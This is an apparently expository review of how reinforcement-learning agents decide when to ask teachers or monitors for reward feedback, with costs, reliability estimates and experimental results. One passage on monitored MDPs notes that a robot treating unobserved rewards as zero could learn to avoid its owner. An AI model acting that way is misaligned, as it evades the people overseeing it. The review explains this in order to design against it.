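| none, or a tie | 0.5 | 0.15 | 7 visits | 7 visits |
| one "right" | 0.9 | 0.018 | 56 visits | 27 visits |
| one "wrong" | 0.1 | 0 | never | 44 visits |

Krueger and colleagues say that one-step rules stop asking too early because a single new observation usually doesn't change which option looks best. The problem is worse with unreliable teachers. At C = 0.55, even two net "right" labels leave the belief just short of the 0.6 that would justify a switch, so an agent that looks one label ahead would not ask its first question. Yet asking for up to three labels, and stopping at the first "wrong", would be worthwhile with 296 or more visits.

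The sorting robot would keep asking after a "wrong" label. That would be the right choice with 44 or more visits left, but the robot would also ask with only two left, when no answer could bring enough benefit to justify asking.

These calculations assume that the teacher can judge the action without the agent taking it, but in active reinforcement learning the agent has to take the action to learn about it. After a "wrong" label, taking the action means giving up a sure 0.6 for an expected 0.1, and the two-label plan is worthwhile only if there are at least 63 visits.

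### When to stop, and what learning costs

In a bandit, the best strategy is to pay for a number of rounds and then stop for good. If the agent declines to pay in one round, it has the same information in the next round but one fewer round in which to use an answer, so paying can't have become worthwhile. This argument depends on the rewards staying the same over time and on there being only one situation to ask about. An agent that moves between states may well decline to ask in one state and ask in the next.

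Worst-case regret also grows faster when the agent must pay to see rewards. Over n rounds, it grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The difference comes from pairs of arms that are nearly equal. If their average rewards differ by a small gap g, the agent needs about 1/g² observations to tell which is better. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse arm loses only g, so the agent loses about g × 1/g² = 1/g while finding the better arm. An agent that never finds out may lose g in every round, or g × n over n rounds. The worst gap is g = n^(−1/2), where these two losses are equal at n^(1/2).

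Finding the better of two arms takes about 1/g² observations, where g is the gap between their average rewards. If the agent pays a fixed fee c for each observation, this costs about c/g². Playing the worse arm for all n rounds loses g × n. The two losses are equal when g = (c/n)^(1/3), and each is then about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

Worst-case regret therefore grows with the cube root of the price, so a teacher who charges eight times as much only doubles it. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) finds the same exponents in a harder problem, where the best arm depends on a context described by d numbers. The characteristic term of the regret is (cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case.

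### Why the usual ways of exploring never ask

Many reinforcement learning agents explore through optimism, which means they act as if each uncertain reward were as high as it could plausibly be. This works when the agent sees its rewards, because it can correct its estimate after a disappointing one. But when seeing a reward costs an extra c, an agent that plans as if its estimates were true expects to learn nothing from looking, so it never pays and never corrects its estimates.

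Thompson sampling fails in the same way. The agent draws one possible set of rewards from its beliefs and plans as if those rewards were the real ones, so it sees nothing to gain by paying to observe them. A Q-learning agent that treats "act" and "act and pay" as separate actions learns that the second is always worse by c. Schulze and Evans note that such agents may never ask and so learn nothing.

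In principle, an agent could calculate the best strategy exactly by working backwards from the last round through everything it might have observed. For arms whose reward is either 0 or 1, the number of cases grows as n^(2K), where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of arms. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^48 cases.

Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of observations in a row it would take for the second-best arm to look as good as the best. It also estimates R, the regret it should expect if it committed to the current best arm for all the remaining rounds. It pays only if

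c × m < α × R

where α is a number that the designer sets. Otherwise it commits to the arm and never pays again. Because m can be larger than one, the agent doesn't dismiss a question merely because a single answer would leave its choice unchanged.

In the example above, let m be the smallest number of labels that could change the agent's choice, and let α be 1. After one "wrong" label, m is 2, and committing to the alternative has a 0.1 probability of losing 0.4 per visit, an expected loss of 0.04 per visit. The agent asks if 2 < 0.04 × visits, so it asks when there are at least 51 visits. The minimum is 6 visits at a tie and 17 after one "right" label.

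The thresholds for looking two labels ahead were 44, 7 and 27, so the heuristic comes much closer to them than one-step reasoning does. After a "right" label, the heuristic makes the agent ask too readily because R measures what certainty would be worth, and one label gives less than certainty. After a "wrong" label, it makes the agent ask slightly too reluctantly because it counts the full price of two labels, although the agent usually stops after the first.

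Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on bandits with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best competing method, but it handled the change in query cost better. Two of its three competitors ignored the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result. On a six-armed bandit, the heuristic had slightly lower average regret than an agent that stopped querying at a preset time, and its results depended less on α than the other agent's did on the stopping time.

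### Rewards not worth knowing

In a task with many states, an agent can save money by never asking about the rewards of some of them. Every game of chess begins from the same board, so a reward for reaching that board can't affect how anyone should play. Krueger and colleagues call such states unavoidable. The agent always sees the next state, so it can also learn for free where its actions lead. It may do well to learn this first and pay to see rewards later.

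To find out which rewards matter, Krueger and colleagues compare two agents. One has the current agent's beliefs, and the other also knows R(s,a), the reward for action a in state s. The value of information, VOI, is how much more the informed agent's policy would earn in an episode, averaged over the environments that the current agent considers possible. The agent then asks about each action up to N(s,a) times:

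N(s,a) = k × E × VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, and k sets how readily the agent asks. For an unavoidable state, VOI is zero, so N is zero too.

A drawback of the formula is that k = 1 always lets the agent spend the entire value of the information on obtaining it. In the earlier example, at a tie, knowing for certain whether the action is good would gain 0.2 points per visit. With 50 episodes left and one visit in each, the agent may buy 50 × 0.2 / 1 = 10 labels. They cost 10 points, which is the full value of certainty. The agent recalculates as it learns, so it will usually stop earlier, but the limit is still generous.

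Krueger and colleagues set k to 1 in their experiments, which ran for 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. In the "long-Y" task, a corridor leads to a fork, and only the two states at the end are worth asking about. The value-of-information agents did best there because they didn't ask about rewards in the corridor.

The value-of-information agents lost in the "chain", a row of ten states with a reward only at the far end, and in a 4 × 4 grid. The agents that beat them used the same N for every action, chosen at the start of each episode by simulating several values and picking the one that did best over the time remaining. In the chain, the value-of-information agents collected more reward but paid for so many queries that their net total was lower. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might have helped, which fits the arithmetic above.

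The value-of-information agents also asked relatively little in the early episodes, when an answer stays useful longest. To save computation, they estimated the value of information from a single environment sampled from their beliefs. Even a valuable fact makes no difference in many such samples, so the agents often estimated that asking wasn't worthwhile. When each query carried a penalty of 10, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard to learn and the agent began with optimistic beliefs. Krueger and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

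### One question to an operator

A robot's operator may be able to answer questions about places the robot has not reached yet. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues let an agent ask what reward a state gives or where an action is likely to lead. The agent always treats the answer as correct.

To measure the value of an answer, the agent compares its new policy with its old one, judging both by what it now knows. Measured this way, the gain is never negative, even when the answer is bad news. In the earlier example, a "wrong" label after a "right" one lowers the agent's expected reward from 0.9 to 0.6. Without that label, the agent would have kept taking an action whose expected reward, given the label, is 0.5. The answer's gain is therefore 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, rather than a loss of 0.3. Multiplying by the 18% chance of that answer gives the 0.018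 found before.

The expected myopic gain of a question is this gain averaged over the possible answers. The agent subtracts each question's cost from its expected gain, picks the question with the largest result, and asks it only if that result is positive. Cohn and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal if the agent can ask only one question, only in its current state, and never changes its policy after the answer.

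Looking only one question ahead does less harm here than with fallible labels, because a single answer from the operator is conclusive. After a "wrong" label in the earlier example, a certain answer would gain 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per visit, while one more fallible label would gain nothing. The agent can still miss questions that are useful only in combination.

In a grid of nine states, the agent's question about where an action leads gained 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for a random question. The best single question, chosen with hindsight, gained 0.740. Cohn and colleagues then violated the conditions of their proof one at a time.

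First, the agent could learn more after its question. In a small decision tree, it valued the question at 0.0212. If it then received one random fact anyway, the question added only 0.0164, and with two random facts only 0.0121. At a query cost of 0.015, the agent would ask in both cases, but with two facts it would lose by asking. An agent that will learn a lot from its own experience should therefore value a question less than this method suggests.

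Second, they let the agent ask twice, choosing each question as if it were the last. In the grid, its two questions about rewards gained 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair, because it could choose the second question after seeing the first answer. Its two questions about where actions lead gained 1.17, slightly less than the 1.25 for the best fixed pair.

Third, the agent could put off asking until it reached a state where some answer would change its next action. In the grid, waiting raised the gain from 0.715 to 0.869 for questions about where actions lead, because by then the agent knew which dangerous state it was near. Waiting made no difference for questions about rewards, because the answers helped the agent choose its route from the start.

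The method also avoids a kind of pointless question that agents ask when they rely only on their confidence. Suppose every action in some state leads to the same place with the same reward. An agent that can't tell which action is best may ask for help there, as the sorting robot would. The expected myopic gain of asking is zero, because no answer could improve the outcome.

### Planning several questions ahead

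An agent that plans further has to consider what it would know after each possible answer, and what it would ask then. Schulze and Evans handle this by including the agent's beliefs in its state, so that asking for an answer is an action that leads to a new state. The resulting problem is far too large to solve exactly, so their agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones.

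BAMCP, an existing version of this search, hardly ever asked. In a simulated future, the agent is charged the fee immediately but benefits only if it goes on to use the answer many times. BAMCP searched only part of the future carefully, and after that the simulated agent followed a policy learned from real answers. Because the real agent seldom asked, that policy was close to random and did not use the simulated answers. Asking therefore looked useless, and the agent learned nothing that could have improved the policy.

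In Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, the simulated agent learns from simulated answers as it goes. The search also runs several simulations from a new branch before deciding whether to pursue it, so one unlucky simulation doesn't rule out a question.

Schulze and Evans first tested BAMCP++ on a two-armed bandit. The arms gave 1 point with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and each query subtracted 0.5 points. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that always took the better arm and made three queries. With 12 rounds, it didn't ask, although asking was worthwhile. In such a short game, asking raises the score only if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards, and few simulated futures are free of mistakes.

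They then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler rules. In one, the agent asks about each action the first N times it takes that action. The other is a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic in which the designer sets m by hand. In the fork tasks, the agent has a real choice in only one state. If the fork comes late, only the rewards at the fork are worth querying, but if it comes early, all rewards are. The table gives the average total reward minus query costs, for forks of size 5.

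| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First N times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ clearly did best on the random tasks, where it also had the advantage of knowing the distribution Schulze and Evans had drawn them from. With 50 episodes, asking the first N times did best on both forks. The agent then has longer to make up the reward it lost on needless questions, so choosing them carefully matters less. Planning also becomes harder, because the early fork then has 250 steps and BAMCP++ had to search them with the same number of simulations as in the shorter tasks.

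The experimental setup also favored the simple rule. Schulze and Evans tuned N on the random tasks, and all rewards were either 0 or 1, so a single N suited nearly every action. If some rewards varied much more than others, the agent would need many more observations of those rewards, and a fixed N would work poorly.

### When the agent has to work to be seen

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty of c. But a household robot can't see what its owner thinks of its work while the owner is out, however large a penalty it would accept. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the problem into two parts. The environment is the task itself, with its usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor is whatever lets the agent see those rewards, such as a person or a sensor, and it has states,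 actions and rewards of its own.

At each step, the agent takes one action in the environment and one in the monitor. It then receives either a number or a blank in place of the environment's reward. The agent tries to maximise the sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including those it doesn't see. If the monitor's only actions are "ask" and "don't ask", and asking has a reward of −c, the problem is active reinforcement learning. Other monitors require planning. For example, a robot may have to carry a tool into a room with a camera, or save an experiment for the evening, when its owner is home.

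The robot must not treat a blank reward as zero. Spilling water is just as bad when nobody is watching. A robot that treated blanks as zeros could learn to avoid its owner, because that would seem to prevent bad rewards.

Optimism fails here as well. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button, and it loses points for pressing it. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are valuable, skips the button and takes the nearer one. Because it doesn't see the reward, it never learns that this coin is the small one, and it does the same in every episode.

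Their solution is to explore without regard to reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each combination of state and action, including those of the monitor. It occasionally seeks out the combination it has tried least, though less often over time, so it eventually presses the button. In tests with five kinds of monitor, four of which imposed a penalty of 0.2 for showing rewards, this was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every task.

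The comparison leaves out the fees the agent paid while learning, because Parisi and colleagues scored only its current policy, with exploration switched off. Their agent also kept buying observations after it had learned the best possible policy. The method therefore shows how an agent can be sure to learn eventually, but unlike Krueger and colleagues' regret formula, it doesn't weigh each observation against its price.

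### Rewards that nobody will ever show

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example if no camera covers the cellar. The agent then can't tell which of several possible tasks it is facing. If no policy is best for all of them, the problem is "unsolvable". *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent assume that every reward it can never see is as bad as possible, so it prefers a visible bar of gold to a hidden prize that might be a treasure chest or a snake.

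It is hard for an agent to tell a reward that is always hidden from one it has not seen yet. If it assumes the worst too soon, it will avoid places it needs to investigate, but it will
search forever if it keeps assuming that every hidden reward can be found. Kazemipour and colleagues let the agent spend some episodes trying to see rewards it has never seen. In the others, it does as well as it can while assuming the worst about any reward still hidden. In their experiments, the number of search episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the agent searched less and less often.

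They also proved the first limit on how long learning takes in such problems. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of seeing the visible reward that is shown least often. A monitor that works 5% of the time can therefore make learning take about 20 times as long as one that always works. The agent found the best cautious policy even with such a monitor. It needed about 30% fewer steps when the researchers told it in advance how the monitor worked, so it may be worth telling a robot when its owner will be at home.

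Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new method beat the exploration method of Parisi and colleagues in 43 and matched it in the other five. In the task that tested caution, the hidden cells carried the worst reward, −10. Avoiding them would have gained the agent nothing if they had been harmless.

All these methods keep a table of states and treat each state separately. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table with a neural network that predicts rewards, so the agent can apply what it learned under supervision to places where nobody watches. The paper's robot waters plants in a room with more than 10^18 possible states. It gains 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one.

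The preprint of the same paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), describes a version in which the robot can ask to be watched but loses 0.2 points a step for it. The robot that predicted its unseen rewards quickly learned the task and stopped asking. A robot that counted unseen rewards as zero never stopped asking, even long after it had learned what to do, because watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 points when someone was watching and nothing otherwise.

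In another version, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered the plants on the right nearly as well, although an agent that treats every state separately cannot solve this problem. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus lost the robot a point, but it never saw the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though the cacti looked different to it.

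To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 networks on the same observed rewards. The robot repeatedly drew ten of them at random and improved its policy according to the one or the five that predicted the worst results. This time it could see its rewards for both ordinary plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also held new kinds of plants. The original robot watered one of these kinds about four times per episode, nearly as often as the ordinary plants beside it. The careful robots watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered the ordinary plants slightly more than before. If the new plants did need water, though, the careful robots would let them dry out, and they had no way to ask whether to water them.

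## Requests to several teachers who may be wrong

An agent can only work out how useful a label is if it knows how often the teacher is right. When it collects labels from several people, it usually doesn't know how reliable each person is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes an agent that estimates each teacher's reliability while it learns. After each episode, the agent asks about the actions it is least sure of. It combines labels much as Advise does, but Advise assumes a single teacher with a known reliability C.

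### Working out whom to believe

Suppose four teachers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 judge the same action. Under the Advise formula, a "right" label from each of them multiplies the odds that the action is good by 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43 respectively, and a "wrong" label divides the odds by the same factor. If the most reliable teacher says "wrong" and the other three say "right", the odds change by a factor of 4 × 1.5 × 0.43 / 9 = 0.29. Starting from even odds, the action then has a 22% chance of being good. An agent that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for every teacher would put the chance at 94%.

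The agent has to judge the teachers and the actions together, because it can't tell who is reliable without knowing which actions are good. Erskine and colleagues use variational inference, which approximates several unknown quantities by updating them in turn:

1. The agent takes its own policy as a first guess at which action is best in each state.
2. It marks each teacher's labels against this guess. If an action has a 0.8 probability of being the best, a "right" label for it counts as 0.8 of a correct label and 0.2 of an incorrect one.
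3. It adds up these marks over all states and updates its estimate of each teacher's reliability.
4. It weighs the labels by the new reliabilities and recalculates the probability that each action is best.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle, and then chooses its actions with the resulting probabilities.

The agent starts as if it had already seen 90 correct and 10 incorrect labels from each teacher. After n more labels, r of them correct, its estimate of C is (90 + r) / (100 + n). This estimate changes slowly. Even if the agent could tell perfectly which labels were correct, a teacher with a true reliability of 0.3 would have to give 200 labels before the estimate fell to 0.5. Until then, the agent would interpret that teacher's labels the wrong way round. Starting from 9 correct and 1 incorrect would cut this to 20 labels, but the agent could then more easily misjudge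 a good teacher as unreliable while its own guesses were still poor.

The agent needs some initial trust in its teachers, though. If a state has only two actions, up and down, any set of labels fits "up is best and the teachers are 80% reliable" exactly as well as "down is best and the teachers are 20% reliable". Only the agent's initial trust and its own rewards can distinguish these two explanations.

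An earlier version of the method worked well with simulated teachers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) used eight simulated teachers in Pac-Man, with reliabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, and the agent's estimates of those reliabilities converged on the true values. When they tested teachers one at a time, a teacher with a reliability of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent can reverse a teacher's labels if that teacher is known to be usually wrong.

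Erskine and colleagues compared an agent that estimated C with one that always assumed C was 0.8. The second agent learned poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, but did slightly better than the first when it was 0.8. Estimating C is therefore worthwhile unless the designer already has good information about the teachers.

Both versions give each teacher a single reliability for the whole task. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) points out that a teacher may know one part of a task well and another part badly. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating reliability separately for groups of states. This would need more labels, because the agent would have to learn each reliability estimate from only some of a teacher's answers.

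### Ranking actions by doubt

To decide what to ask, the agent first uses its own experience to calculate how likely each action is to be the best. It treats an action's true Q-value as normally distributed around its estimate, with a standard deviation of σ/√N, where N is the number of times it has tried the action and σ is a number the designer sets. In one test, Erskine and colleagues set σ² to 5,000. With that setting, if two actions have estimates 20 points apart, the action with the higher estimate has a 67% chance of being better after five tries of each, 92% after 50 and 99.8% after 200.

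The agent multiplies this probability by the one from the labels. It then divides by the action's initial probability, which would otherwise count twice, and rescales the result.

The result, p, has to become a measure of doubt. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question, Shannon entropy, is highest at p = 0.5. That is unsuitable here. With four actions, an agent that knows nothing gives each of them 0.25, and ordinary entropy would rate it as less unsure than an agent that has narrowed the choice to two. The researchers' "one-vs-all" entropy moves the peak to 1/K, where K is the number of actions:

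p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(K − 1))

H = −p′ × log₂(p′) − (1 − p′) × log₂(1 − p′)

For four actions and p = 0.25, p′ is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/3) = 0.5, so H is 1, its highest value. For p = 0.9, p′ is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1/3) = 0.964.

| Probability that the action is best, p | p′ | One-vs-all entropy, H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.22 |

After each episode, the agent calculates H for every state-action pair it has just gone through and asks the teachers about the pairs with the highest values. It therefore never asks about situations it hasn't encountered. Teachers can answer a batch of questions when it suits them, whereas the sorting robot stands still until its teacher comes. But the answers arrive too late to prevent a mistake in that episode.

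Unlike the value of information, entropy doesn't rule out pointless questions. If the agent is sure that two of the four actions are equally good, each has p = 0.5 and an entropy of 0.81. An action that the agent is 90% sure of has an entropy of only 0.22, even if the alternative is fatal, so the agent will ask about the tie first.

This method also has no penalty for requests, so the agent asks about the top-ranked pairs even when it is nearly certain about all of them. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) studies the effect of an entropy threshold at different levels of expert accuracy. A threshold would at least let the agent stop asking once it has little doubt left.

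The agent's hardest questions may also be hard for its teachers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Error-detecting software flagged 39% of the 321,600 comparisons as possibly mislabelled. The paper argues that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If teachers err most on the questions the agent selects, its estimate of C may be right on average but too high for a particular question.

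### Where the requests helped

In most of their tests, Erskine and colleagues used four simulated teachers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. They compared their agent with one that had no teachers and one that asked about randomly chosen pairs from its episodes, a control that the study of the sorting robot lacked.

The three games were Pac-Man, Taxi (the agent fetches a passenger and drives to a destination) and Frozen Lake (the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes). The scores are areas under the learning curve over 1,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs.

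| Game | No teachers | Random requests | Highest-entropy requests | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 | 5% |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 | 0.3% |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 6% |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 1% |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 38% |

On the easy, medium and hard maps, every successful route must pass through certain gaps between the holes, so the agent needs to know the right action there. If only three steps of a 30-step crossing are at a gap, nine in ten random requests are made at other steps. On an open map or in Taxi, there are many ways to succeed, so a missing label may only send the agent along a different route. Erskine and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in such places is spread over several acceptable actions, and the example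 of the tie shows how this can lead to useless requests.

The pattern does not always hold. The gain was larger on the open map than on the easy map, even though the easy map has a gap. The researchers also say they need to do more work to explain the Taxi result.

They then tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The agent chose one of six insulin doses based on the patient's blood glucose, recent carbohydrates, active insulin and the time of day. Its score was the percentage of time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during 2,000 training episodes.

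| Simulated patient | No teachers | Random requests | Highest-entropy requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

This task had five simulated teachers, each of whom gave feedback only 10% of the time. If they responded independently, 59% of requests got no label. The agent still benefited from choosing its questions, perhaps because few of the six doses are suitable at any moment. But most of the improvement came from having labels at all. For the adult, random requests added 20 percentage points, and choosing the requests better added another eight. There were only three patients, with five runs each. The scores also cover the whole of training, so they don't show whether the final policies differed.

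These tests used only simulated teachers. Their error rates were fixed, as the method assumes, and they never became tired or changed their minds. The results show that the agent can identify unreliable teachers when its model of them is correct, but they don't show how well it would do with a group of real people.

### Checking labels without asking again

An agent that doubts a label can sometimes check it against its own rewards. In REPaIR, which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues published in 2020, the robot remembers the highest total reward of any episode in which it took a given action in a given state and received a given label. Call this R, and let R_min and R_max be the lowest and highest of these totals over everything it has tried. Its trust in a "right" label is

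t = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

and its trust in a "wrong" label is 1 − t. When they combined REPaIR with policy shaping in simulation, the researchers had the robot keep labels with a trust of at least 0.35, reverse those at 0.05 or below, and ignore the rest.

This can correct a mistake such as the tired teacher approving a restart with empty boxes. If the resulting total of −10 is the lowest, trust in that "right" label is 0, and the robot changes it to "wrong".

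REPaIR can also reverse correct labels. In the researchers' simulation, the robot had to put six objects into two bins and could score at most 94 points. Suppose it puts in an unnecessary object, takes it out again and finishes with 92. The teacher correctly labels the unnecessary move "wrong". But if totals range from −10 to 94, trust in this label is 1 − 102/104 = 0.02, so the robot changes it to "right". The method is therefore better at catching disastrous advice than at keeping criticism of small mistakes.

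Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compared REPaIR with ordinary policy shaping at ten fixed values of C. When the teacher was right in 40% of states, REPaIR did better than all ten. When the teacher was right in 80%, it did better than five, about the same as three and worse than two. With two other learning methods and perfect feedback, it did worse than at least half of the fixed values. REPaIR helps designers who don't know how good the feedback is and so don't know how to set C.

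They also tried REPaIR on a robot arm that was learning to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera, and the arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of its positions. REPaIR scored 1,788, against 1,680 for policy shaping with C = 0.8, but with five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). The example still shows why asking again can be useless, since the camera will keep giving the same wrong feedback as long as the arm is in the way.

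If the agent has no rewards to compare with, it needs some other evidence. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) gives it a small set of labels known to be correct. The agent trains a classifier on them to predict the teacher's labels, then reverses the labels that differ most from the classifier's predictions. The agent learned with up to 40% of the teacher's labels wrong, but the researchers told it the error rate, made every label equally likely to be wrong, and used a scripted teacher.

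In a pole-balancing task, an agent without this filter also learned when 40% of the labels were wrong, provided it could request as many as it wanted. Correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones. Filtering is thus most useful when the agent can make only a limited number of requests.

### What a teacher's silence means

People often give no label at all. In their Pac-Man study, Cederborg and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change what this silence meant. They told half of the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged games they had already judged without these instructions, mirrored so that they looked new.

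| What teachers heard about silence | Score, easier board | Score, harder board |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 462 | 413 |
| silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels clearly less useful. One likely reason is that the instructions also told them to press "correct" only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, which would have removed many helpful approvals. Even when teachers were told that silence meant "could be better", the agent learned more by treating it as approval. That may reflect a natural habit, or again just the quality of the recorded games. Cederborg and colleagues suggest adapting the interpretation of silence to each teacher.

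He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, developed a way to do this. Their agent assumes that people are less likely to approve of an action the further it is from the one they prefer. If the distance is d, the probabilities are

Pr("right") = μ₊ × e^(−d²/2σ²)

Pr("wrong") = μ₋ × (1 − (1 − ε) × e^(−d²/2σ²))

and the person is silent otherwise. Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the highest probabilities of praise and criticism, σ sets how quickly approval falls with distance, and ε is a small number that leaves some chance of criticism even for the preferred action. Take two invented teachers, both with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. One praises readily (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.6) and the other criticises readily (μ₊ = 0.5, μ₋ = 0.9).

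| Distance from preferred action | Silence, praises readily | Silence, criticises readily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 | 21% | 34% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |

Silence suggests that an action was wrong if the person praises readily, and that it was right if they criticise readily. The agent doesn't know these habits at first, so it considers all possible values of μ₊ and μ₋ when it infers which actions the person prefers, and it adjusts σ to fit the feedback so far.

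In one experiment, 40 students taught the agent which of ten brightness levels a lamp should have for reading, watching videos and talking. The agent needed 6.0 steps per situation on average, compared with 8.2 for a method that assumes people approve only of the best action. When the students set the lamp themselves, they needed 7.9 steps, partly because they tended to go from too bright to very dark. Asking people for the best action is therefore not always the quickest way to find it. The agent needed fewer labels than there were levels because a label for one brightness is also evidence about similar ones. However, it didn't decide when to ask, because the students responded after every change.

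Silence is harder to interpret after a request, because the person may not have noticed the request. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) treats missing feedback as random, since people don't always respond even when an action is correct. This is the safer assumption for a robot that stops asking after one approval, because otherwise it could mistake silence from an empty room for approval and stop asking. *FRESH* (2020) avoids some of the guesswork by adding a "not sure" button, and a "skip" button for when the teacher has given enough feedback. The agent in that study doesn't learn from either button, but an agent could respond to "not sure" by asking someone else.

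### The same question again, or another person

Asking a second person usually brings more information than asking the same person twice. Suppose each person judges actions correctly 80% of the time and one person has said "right", which makes the action 80% likely to be good. If a second person independently agrees, the probability rises to 94%. If the agent instead asks the first person again, and half the time that person repeats the earlier answer without thinking, a second "right" raises the probability only to 86%.

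Two people can also share a misunderstanding, so their errors aren't always independent. And there can be good reasons to ask the same person again. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed COACH for teachers whose standards shift as the learner improves. An agent with such a teacher may need to ask again about behavior the teacher approved early on.

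The choice between one expert and several novices depends on what each charges per label. One label from a teacher with C = 0.9 provides about as much evidence as three more labels for one answer than for the other from teachers with C = 0.7. Reaching that lead takes 6.4 labels on average, because some of the novices' labels cancel out. Assuming the teachers' errors are independent, novices are the better choice only if each of their labels costs less than about a sixth of the expert's. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found in simulations that more consistent advice made an important difference, while more frequent advice did not necessarily help.

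Erskine and colleagues' agent sends its questions to the whole crowd. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent decide at each step whether to act or to ask, and which teacher to ask, given each teacher's price. The agent plans ahead with a tree search, like Schulze and Evans's agent. Its teachers compare two items instead of labelling actions, and they choose the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the difference in value and β is the teacher's accuracy.

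With comparisons, a less accurate teacher can tell the agent more than a more accurate one. In one of the paper's examples, the agent recommends conferences to a student. Benchmark papers are worth 5 points, and the best conference depends on whether application papers are worth 6 or 8. A perfect teacher prefers the application paper in both cases, so the agent can't learn from the answers which value is right. A teacher with β = 0.5 would prefer it 82% of the time if it is worth 8 and 62% of the time if it is worth 6. By asking this teacher the same question repeatedly, the agent can estimate how much more application papers are worth.

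In 20 simulated versions of this task, the agent that chose its teacher earned more than one that got a teacher at random. It also beat agents that asked on a fixed schedule, but that comparison favored it because Freedman and colleagues let the scheduled agents ask only a teacher with β = 0.01, who picks the better paper 51.7% of the time even when the difference is 7 points.

They also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were medical tests costing from $1.20 to $62. An agent that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than the agent that chose its tests. Only the agent that chose its tests found the best vaccine, which matters if people will use the result after the trial ends.

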